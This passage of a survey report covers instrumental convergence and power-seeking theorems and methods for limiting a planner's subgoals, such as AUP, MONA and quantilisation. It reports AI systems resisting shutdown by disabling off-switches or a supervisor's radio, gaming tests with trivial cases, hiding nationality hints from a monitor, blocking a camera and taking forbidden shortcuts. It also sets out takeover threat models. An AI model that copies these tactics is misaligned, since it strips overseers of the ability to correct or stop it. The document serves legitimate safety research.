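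| Definition of more power | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| The position offers every lottery that the other does, and some more | more likely to choose it than the other |
| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and some more, once outcomes are relabelled | at least as likely to choose it |
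| It extends the other's range in every direction, once outcomes are relabelled | more likely to choose it than the other |

Survival usually fits the first definition. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as being off by doing nothing, so staying on only adds to what it can bring about. If the office robot can still switch itself off later, staying on is strictly better in three-quarters of cases and equally good in the rest. Free information also fits the first definition, because the agent can always ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power come close to the second. Tarsney acknowledges that all these matches are idealised. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so the first two definitions rarely apply exactly.

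The third definition gives the weakest guarantee, as an example shows. One choice leads to outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent pick between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels X and Y, the second choice includes the first choice's lottery and one more. But with the original labels, both of its lotteries make X less likely and Y more likely than the first choice does, so it is better only for an agent that prefers Y to X, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either.

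The philosopher Gallow also gives an agent random desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later, but Gallow finds no separate bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Survival is useful to the agent only if it brings choices. If staying on meant going into a storage cupboard, where the robot could do nothing and could not switch itself off, then staying on and switching off would each lead to one outcome, and the probability that staying on is better would fall to 1/2.

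Tarsney's argument for survival relies on the same condition, so both arguments reach the same conclusion about the cupboard. Their conclusions about power differ more. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also won't necessarily do everything it can to secure them.

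Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions by power and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two kinds of control on offer. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities are:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
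|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent will prefer the first kind of control if its goal is to avoid one particular outcome, and the second if its goal is to achieve one. We can't predict which kind an agent will choose without knowing which type of goal is more common.

The difficulty disappears when absolute power is available. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can bring about whichever one it prefers, so no position has higher expected utility. Expected utility changes gradually with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious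 drawbacks. It is much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet private life.

One agent's power in this sense does not have to reduce another's. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever the others suggest, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and are not willing to defer.

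### Better planning as the common subgoal

Some writers on AI safety propose that the subgoals usually listed as common to many goals are all ways of getting more or better planning towards the agent's goal. An agent that stays on and keeps its goal ensures that at least one planner will still be working towards that goal tomorrow. Information improves the planner's world model, computing power lets it think more, and tools give it more actions to choose from. Even looking up from a phone while walking fits, because it lets the walker plan the next few steps better.

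One objection is that the order could just as well be reversed, since better planning also helps an agent acquire and use resources. Another is that an optimal policy stored as a complete table of what to do in each state can't improve its planning, yet by the theorem of Turner and colleagues it still tends to keep options open. The proposal's defenders reply that anything that acts like a planner counts as one. They admit that this makes their claim close to true by definition, and they value it as a way of organising the list, but it adds no evidence that agents will pursue the items on it.

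The most disputed subgoal is keeping one's current goal. The standard argument is that an agent that wants more paperclips has a reason to prevent itself from coming to want fewer, because that change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has the goal once the change has happened.

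The objection shows that changing a goal need not be irrational, but the planners in this report rank plans by their present goal. If the office robot could either deliver the parcel or accept a new goal that would make it leave the parcel in the hall, it would give the second plan a value of zero because the parcel would not be delivered. It would therefore avoid the change if it foresaw it and could prevent it with little effort. An agent that did not rank plans by its present goal would not have this reason to avoid the change.

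### From useful to pursued

The theorems about expected utility all assume an agent that compares the consequences of its options. Thorstad notes that real systems may not fit this description, and Tarsney doubts the standard argument that any sufficiently well-trained agent must maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways systems might still move towards maximising it. An agent with conflicting preferences may have an incentive to reform them, and designers or training methods that aim at success may favour agents with consistent preferences. Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers many decision procedures that do not maximise expected utility.

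Even a maximiser may give weight to things other than its task. Thorstad argues that the catastrophic version of the thesis requires an agent that cares far too little about disempowering people, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs everything they would lose. A slight error in the agent's values, such as liking green tea too much, would not be enough.

Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have errors that large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it rejected the plan on the grounds that the aim was to reduce suffering. This is evidence that language models can recognise an obviously monstrous plan, but weak evidence about how they act. In the office tests described earlier, agents sometimes took a forbidden shortcut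 after opening the rules against it. But those shortcuts were minor, so they do not show the degree of indifference to human welfare that the catastrophic version requires.

Tarsney replies to this kind of doubt that if most possible goals favour power-seeking, developers need good reason to believe that training has removed the tendency before they deploy a very capable agent. Even a 50% chance that it remained would be alarming. Tarsney leaves open whether the tendency will be hard to remove. An agent might also have a built-in aversion to seeking power. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, but developers who have trained it to respect limits know something about those preferences.

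So far, the agent has sought power because power would help it reach its goal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that trained models could be dangerous without any workable plan. Many tasks require a model to gain access, money or control, and training that rewards success at such tasks may leave it with a tendency to seek these resources even when they are useless. The small model that kept collecting keys after the locked door was gone had a harmless version of this tendency. A model may also take on a power-seeking character learned from its training data.

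Taylor adds that a model can be very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a hack serves a larger plan. Such a model might break into an important system as one step in a takeover that could never succeed. A rational agent would wait for a better chance, so this kind of danger could arrive earlier than the theorems suggest. Taylor supports this with three imagined scenarios, which show how it could happen but not how likely it is.

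Arepo (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that past uses of the term may have been too vague to yield any real predictions. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix this, and says that even on the most favourable reading, the thesis is a poor general model of how AI systems behave.

The charge is fair against phrases such as "a wide range of goals", which specify neither the range nor how to count within it, but it does not apply to the formal versions. Tarsney's definitions are exact, and each theorem states the conditions an agent must meet for its conclusion to follow. These precise versions also predict the least, because few real choices meet their conditions. That supports Arepo's doubts about using the thesis as a general forecast.

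### The version that survives

The claim that some subgoals are useful for most goals holds up best, and it has a firmer basis than random draws of goals, because people mostly give agents tasks that require them to act. Whether the office robot delivers parcels, waters plants or sorts letters, it needs to stay on, with access to the rooms and tools involved, until the task is done. But if its only goal is to keep the files standing, it is safest switched off, and if another robot would deliver the parcel just as reliably, the first gains nothing by staying on. These subgoals can also stop being useful once the task is done.

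Whether a subgoal is worth pursuing depends on the case. Switching off the radio was worthwhile because it took one action and the delivery was worth a hundred. A larger bid for power is worthwhile only if the gain is very large or the agent gives up little to make it. This is why the theoretical case for convergence is strongest for near-absolute power, which is remote from most tasks that agents perform now.

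Experiments are needed to find out what agents will actually pursue. The office tests support only the claim that agents take forbidden shortcuts much more often when the official route is blocked. The theorems alone do not establish the catastrophic version of the convergence claim, which would also require evidence about which goals training produces, how little weight agents with those goals give to people, and whether their attempts would succeed.

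## Ways to limit the subgoals a planner pursues

The office robot switches off its radio because that step raises the expected value of its plan. A designer who foresees this step can leave it out of the robot's task methods or forbid it with an "always" condition. Other remedies address subgoals that nobody foresaw by changing the planner's objective, how far ahead it counts rewards, how hard it optimises, or what information it has about the user's wishes.

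### Penalties on side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that doesn't name any particular effect. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

*R*ᴬᵁᴾ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

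Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest return the agent could get from the *i*-th auxiliary reward function after taking *a*. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a recall would end the robot's work for good. The robot then has a 90% chance of staying able to pursue any auxiliary goal with the radio on, and a 100% chance with it off. Switching off the radio therefore raises every auxiliary value by a ninth, so the penalty is λ/9. Switching it off also gains 9 points, so the robot leaves it on if λ is above 81, ignoring the penalties for its other actions. A fixed penalty of 10 failed when the supervisor called on half of all days. The AUP penalty grows with the chance of a recall, and a λ just above 81 is enough whatever that chance is.

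The penalty deters the robot from switching off the radio only because it covers gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Switching off the radio increases that ability.

The comparison must also cover enough future steps. If the robot does nothing for one step, it can still switch off the radio at the next, so the auxiliary values barely differ and the penalty is almost zero. In an example by Turner and colleagues, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while the full effect would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. They solve this with a world model that predicts what happens if the agent then does nothing for several steps.

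The penalty protects the files less. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the files are standing, with γ = 0.99. Under this goal, doing nothing is worth 100 points and taking the direct route is worth 98, because the robot could come straight back and restack the files. With λ at 82, the penalty is at most about 1.6 points, less than the 2 points the direct route saves. The robot therefore leaves its radio on but still knocks over the files. The penalty would be far larger if the fall destroyed them.

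### The choice of baseline

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The table below also includes relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Version | Side effects it caused |
|---|---|
| No penalty | pushed a crate into a corner for good; bumped into a person; disabled its off-switch |
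| AUP, looking several steps ahead | none |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | disabled its off-switch |
| AUP, losses only | disabled its off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | disabled its off-switch; blocked a moving pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt |
| Relative reachability | disabled its off-switch; put the vase back |

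Comparing the current state with the starting state penalises changes the agent did not cause. If a clerk took the files away to read them, the robot would have a reason to bring them back. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an agent that has collected its reward for rescuing the vase can reduce its penalty by putting it back on the belt. The formula above avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from the present state.

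However, doing nothing can cause harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also occur if it did nothing. "Following the road" might be a better baseline than inaction for a car, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

In one of the grid worlds, five random auxiliary reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal often goes with the ability to pursue others, at least in worlds this small.

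### Helpers, other people and newer penalties

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that an agent may be able to escape the penalty by building a helper. The office robot could program a second robot to deliver the parcel by any means, and then do nothing itself. The office robot might incur a penalty once for building the second robot, but it would incur no penalty for doing nothing afterwards. The second robot has no penalty at all, so it can switch off the radio.

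A related method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) reports that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere with changes already under way, but leaves environments with chance events to later work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both methods protect the agent's own options. Protecting those options may not help other people. For example, a clerk who needs one of the files now gains little from the robot's ability to restack them.

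The strength of the penalty is hard to choose in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it during use:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed after step *t*, α is the average rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. They also replace the auxiliary returns, which take a lot of computation, with scores from several smaller language models.

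In a text adventure that offers chances to lie, steal and hurt people, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty. It fell to 12.7%, 10.9% and 6.2% with targets of 15%, 10% and 5%. The average reward was 54.0 without the penalty and 55.5, 49.0 and 39.5 at those targets, so the loosest target did not reduce the reward and the strictest reduced it by about a quarter.

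Overman and Bayati's guarantee covers only the long-run average of harm, and it assumes that a safe fallback action always exists and that the system observes the harm. Their method suits the files example better than the radio example because the penalty rises only after harm has occurred, and a robot that has cut off its supervisor may also have cut off the reports of harm.

Penalties can discourage useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked each other for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

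*RLVP* (2026) got better results by penalizing the agent for breaking specific rules, such as a rule to check a precondition before acting. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, nearly all runs broke no rules, and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, though the small model rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty. As with "always" conditions, someone has to think of these rules in advance.

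### Short horizons with approval

Switching off the radio costs the robot a point at once and pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents so that later rewards do not count. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The robot can still learn to fetch the key, because the supervisor knows why it needs one.

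Farquhar and colleagues analyse this using Everitt and colleagues' influence diagrams. An ordinary learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the immediate state and its two immediate rewards. The MONA agent may still try to impress the overseer, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

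- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training produced ten copies of one trivial test. For a sorting task, the model tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
- **Judging loan applications.** A model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Without nationality, the best possible score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored more, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor almost never noticed.
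- **Pushing a box into a hole.** A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both, but the MONA agent pushed in one and stopped.

Blocking the camera is much like switching off the radio, since both prevent an interruption that would end the rewards. MONA keeps the robot from switching off the radio only if the supervisor gives that step low approval because it is unwelcome, even though it would help the delivery. If the approval is instead an accurate forecast of the points still to come, switching off the radio scores −1 + 94 = 93 and setting out for the mail room scores −1 + 85 = 84, so the robot still switches off the radio. Farquhar and colleagues prove that whenever approval equals the value of the best continuation, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward.

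MONA therefore helps most against plans whose purpose the overseer can't see, but not against a single bad step that the overseer approves. The direct route knocks the files over in one step, so a supervisor who doesn't know this will happen will approve that route.

The overseer must also judge each step without seeing its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based its approval on the outcome. The hints about nationality returned because they now earned immediate approval.

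MONA usually lowers performance, since an agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a mistake to top players at the time. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose failures people could usually still detect and correct. They also don't guarantee that a short-sighted agent will avoid every harmful long plan, because it might start one by chance if the first steps are rewarding for other reasons.

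*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the box-pushing task. In the published data, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. The MONA agent's figures depend on perfect approval, calculated from a correct solution. When Heath trained a simple model to give the approval, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

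### Choosing from the better plans at random

A planner that accepts any plan worth at least 80 may still switch off the radio, and nothing limits how often it does this. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising, sets a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximising using the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

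A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those that people use for the same job. It ranks them by expected value and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Multiplying each plan's probability by its harm and adding up gives the bound

E[harm | quantiliser] ≤ (1/*q*) · E[harm | base distribution]

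It holds for any harm that is never negative, including harms nobody has listed.

Suppose the base distribution is a record of 1,000 deliveries by human porters. In 5 of them, the porter switched off the radio and took the direct route. In 600, the porter took the direct route with the radio on, and in 395 the detour. Using the robot's values for these plans (93, 84 and 82), the results are:

| Method of choice | Radio off | Files fall | Average value |
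|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the porters (*q* = 1) | 0.5% | 60.5% | 83.3 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 1% | 100% | 84.1 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 5% | 100% | 84.5 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 50% | 100% | 88.5 |
| Maximise | 100% | 100% | 93 |

Quantilisation keeps the robot's use of the switch rare because the porters rarely used it. But quantilisation makes the damage to the files worse, because the porters knocked them over so often that the bound allows the robot to do so at any rate, and the direct route ranks higher.

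The designer must therefore find a source of plans in which serious harm is very rare, and then choose *q*. Farquhar and colleagues object that both steps are hard. The bound also weakens quickly if the robot quantilises each action separately. With *q* = 0.1 and six actions, the bound's factor grows from 10 to a million, so the robot should draw a whole plan at once.

### Asking what the user meant

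The supervisor may have asked for the parcel without mentioning the files because they believed the robot could take the direct route without doing damage. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) formalises this kind of mistake for classical planning. The user states a goal *G*ᴴ, which is part of the true goal *G*\*. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan achieves *G*ᴴ but not *G*\* when the robot carries it out.

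The user also describes a plan that would achieve the true goal if the user's model of the robot were right. In the main example, a user asks for tea and suggests that the robot climb a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, and its own shortest plan would use poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. But it can simulate the suggested plan in the user's model to work out what the user expects. The facts that hold at the end of that simulation, such as "good leaves used" and "ladder used", must include everything the user wants.

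If the robot can make all those facts true in its own way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, for example whether the ladder matters. It orders its questions by estimating how likely each fact is to be part of the goal and how much an answer would settle. It stops asking when it has a plan that covers every fact the user might still want, or when the user insists on something it can't achieve.

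In the office example, the supervisor suggests the six-action plan, which in the supervisor's model ends with the parcel on the desk, the files standing and the radio on. The robot can achieve all of this, so it asks no questions. But because only the final state counts, it knocks over the files and restacks them unless the modeller adds the atom "files have never fallen". With that atom in the model and the back corridor closed, the robot asks whether a fall would matter. If the answer is yes, it reports that no plan exists.

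Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users, whose models lacked some of the actions' preconditions and delete effects. The robot didn't need to ask any questions in 13 of the problems. In the block-stacking problems, it asked almost as many questions as a robot that asks about every fact, for instance an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7.

The main difficulty is that the robot must already have an accurate copy of the user's mistaken model. If it wrongly assumed that the supervisor expected the files to fall, it would leave them on the floor. The method also relies on the user answering correctly. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies the same mismatch for reward functions.

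### Limits that come with being a subgoal

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in January 2025 that instrumental subgoals come with built-in limits. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker has eggs, milk and an oven but no cocoa powder, so getting cocoa becomes a subgoal. Rushing to the shop in a way that smashes the eggs or ruins the oven would defeat the purpose of getting the cocoa, though the baker doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done. The subgoal therefore has an unstated condition that pursuing it must not spoil the other things the cake needs.

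Their second example broadens the limit. A cook in a restaurant bakes a cake for one customer, and the final goal is the restaurant's success. The cook doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense to conserve ingredients and tools in general. Other cooks share the kitchen, so it also makes sense to put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many final goals would impose similar limits. They also suggest that one might build an agent with only instrumental goals, and that it would respect these limits and be easy to correct.

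To work, such an agent would have to treat every task as part of a larger purpose that it only partly knows, and predict how its actions affect other subgoals, including other people's. The limits common to many purposes would also have to be strict enough to rule out seriously harmful steps. Wentworth and Lorell propose this as a research direction but give no method for building the agent.

The limit protects only what the final goal needs. While the office robot fetches the key, it has a reason not to damage the parcel, but no such reason to spare the files, which no later step requires, or the radio, which is an obstacle to the delivery. If the delivery is itself a subgoal of running the office, the robot also has a reason to protect the files, because clerks use them, and the radio, because the supervisor may need it to change the plan. But the robot then has to know, or at least guess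 well, what running the office involves.

A shared purpose can also give an agent reason to pursue the wrong subgoals. The theorems on instrumental convergence suggest that staying on helps achieve many goals, so an agent may have a reason to stay on even if it doesn't know what purpose it serves. It will accept a recall only if it treats the recall as information about what that purpose requires.

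An agent without a final goal still needs some way to choose between actions. It might weigh the purposes it could be serving and pick the action that is best on average across them. But that average then works much like a final goal, and anything missing from the list of purposes is again unprotected.

A subgoal can also lose its limits once an agent learns it separately from the plan, as with the option that kept reaching for the key after a porter had arrived. The implicit condition holds only while the agent keeps checking that the subgoal still serves the plan.

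### What each approach needs to know

| Approach | What it needs in advance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | auxiliary goals, a harmless way of doing nothing, a world model and a strength for the penalty | damage the agent could repair; harm to other people's options; helpers without a penalty |
| MONA | an overseer who can judge each step without seeing its results | a single bad step that the overseer approves; good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
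| Quantilisation | a source of plans that are rarely harmful, and a value for *q* | harms that are common in those plans; long series of separate choices |
| Goal alignment | the user's model of the robot, and a plan the user believes in | errors about the user's model; harm along the way that no atom records |
| Implicit limits of subgoals | the larger purposes that the task serves | anything those purposes do not need |

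Task methods and "always" conditions need more specific knowledge, but they can rule out an action completely, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh an AUP penalty. The approaches can also be combined. If the user's answers to questions reveal that the files must never fall, an "always" condition can enforce that requirement.

An error in the robot's world model affects the approaches differently. If the model doesn't predict that the files will fall, AUP calculates no penalty for the fall, and the robot has nothing to ask about under goal alignment. A MONA overseer who knows the hall can still disapprove of the direct route. The quantiliser's bound also holds, because it depends on how often the porters cause harm, not on the robot's predictions. However, the bound is useful only for harms that the porters rarely cause.
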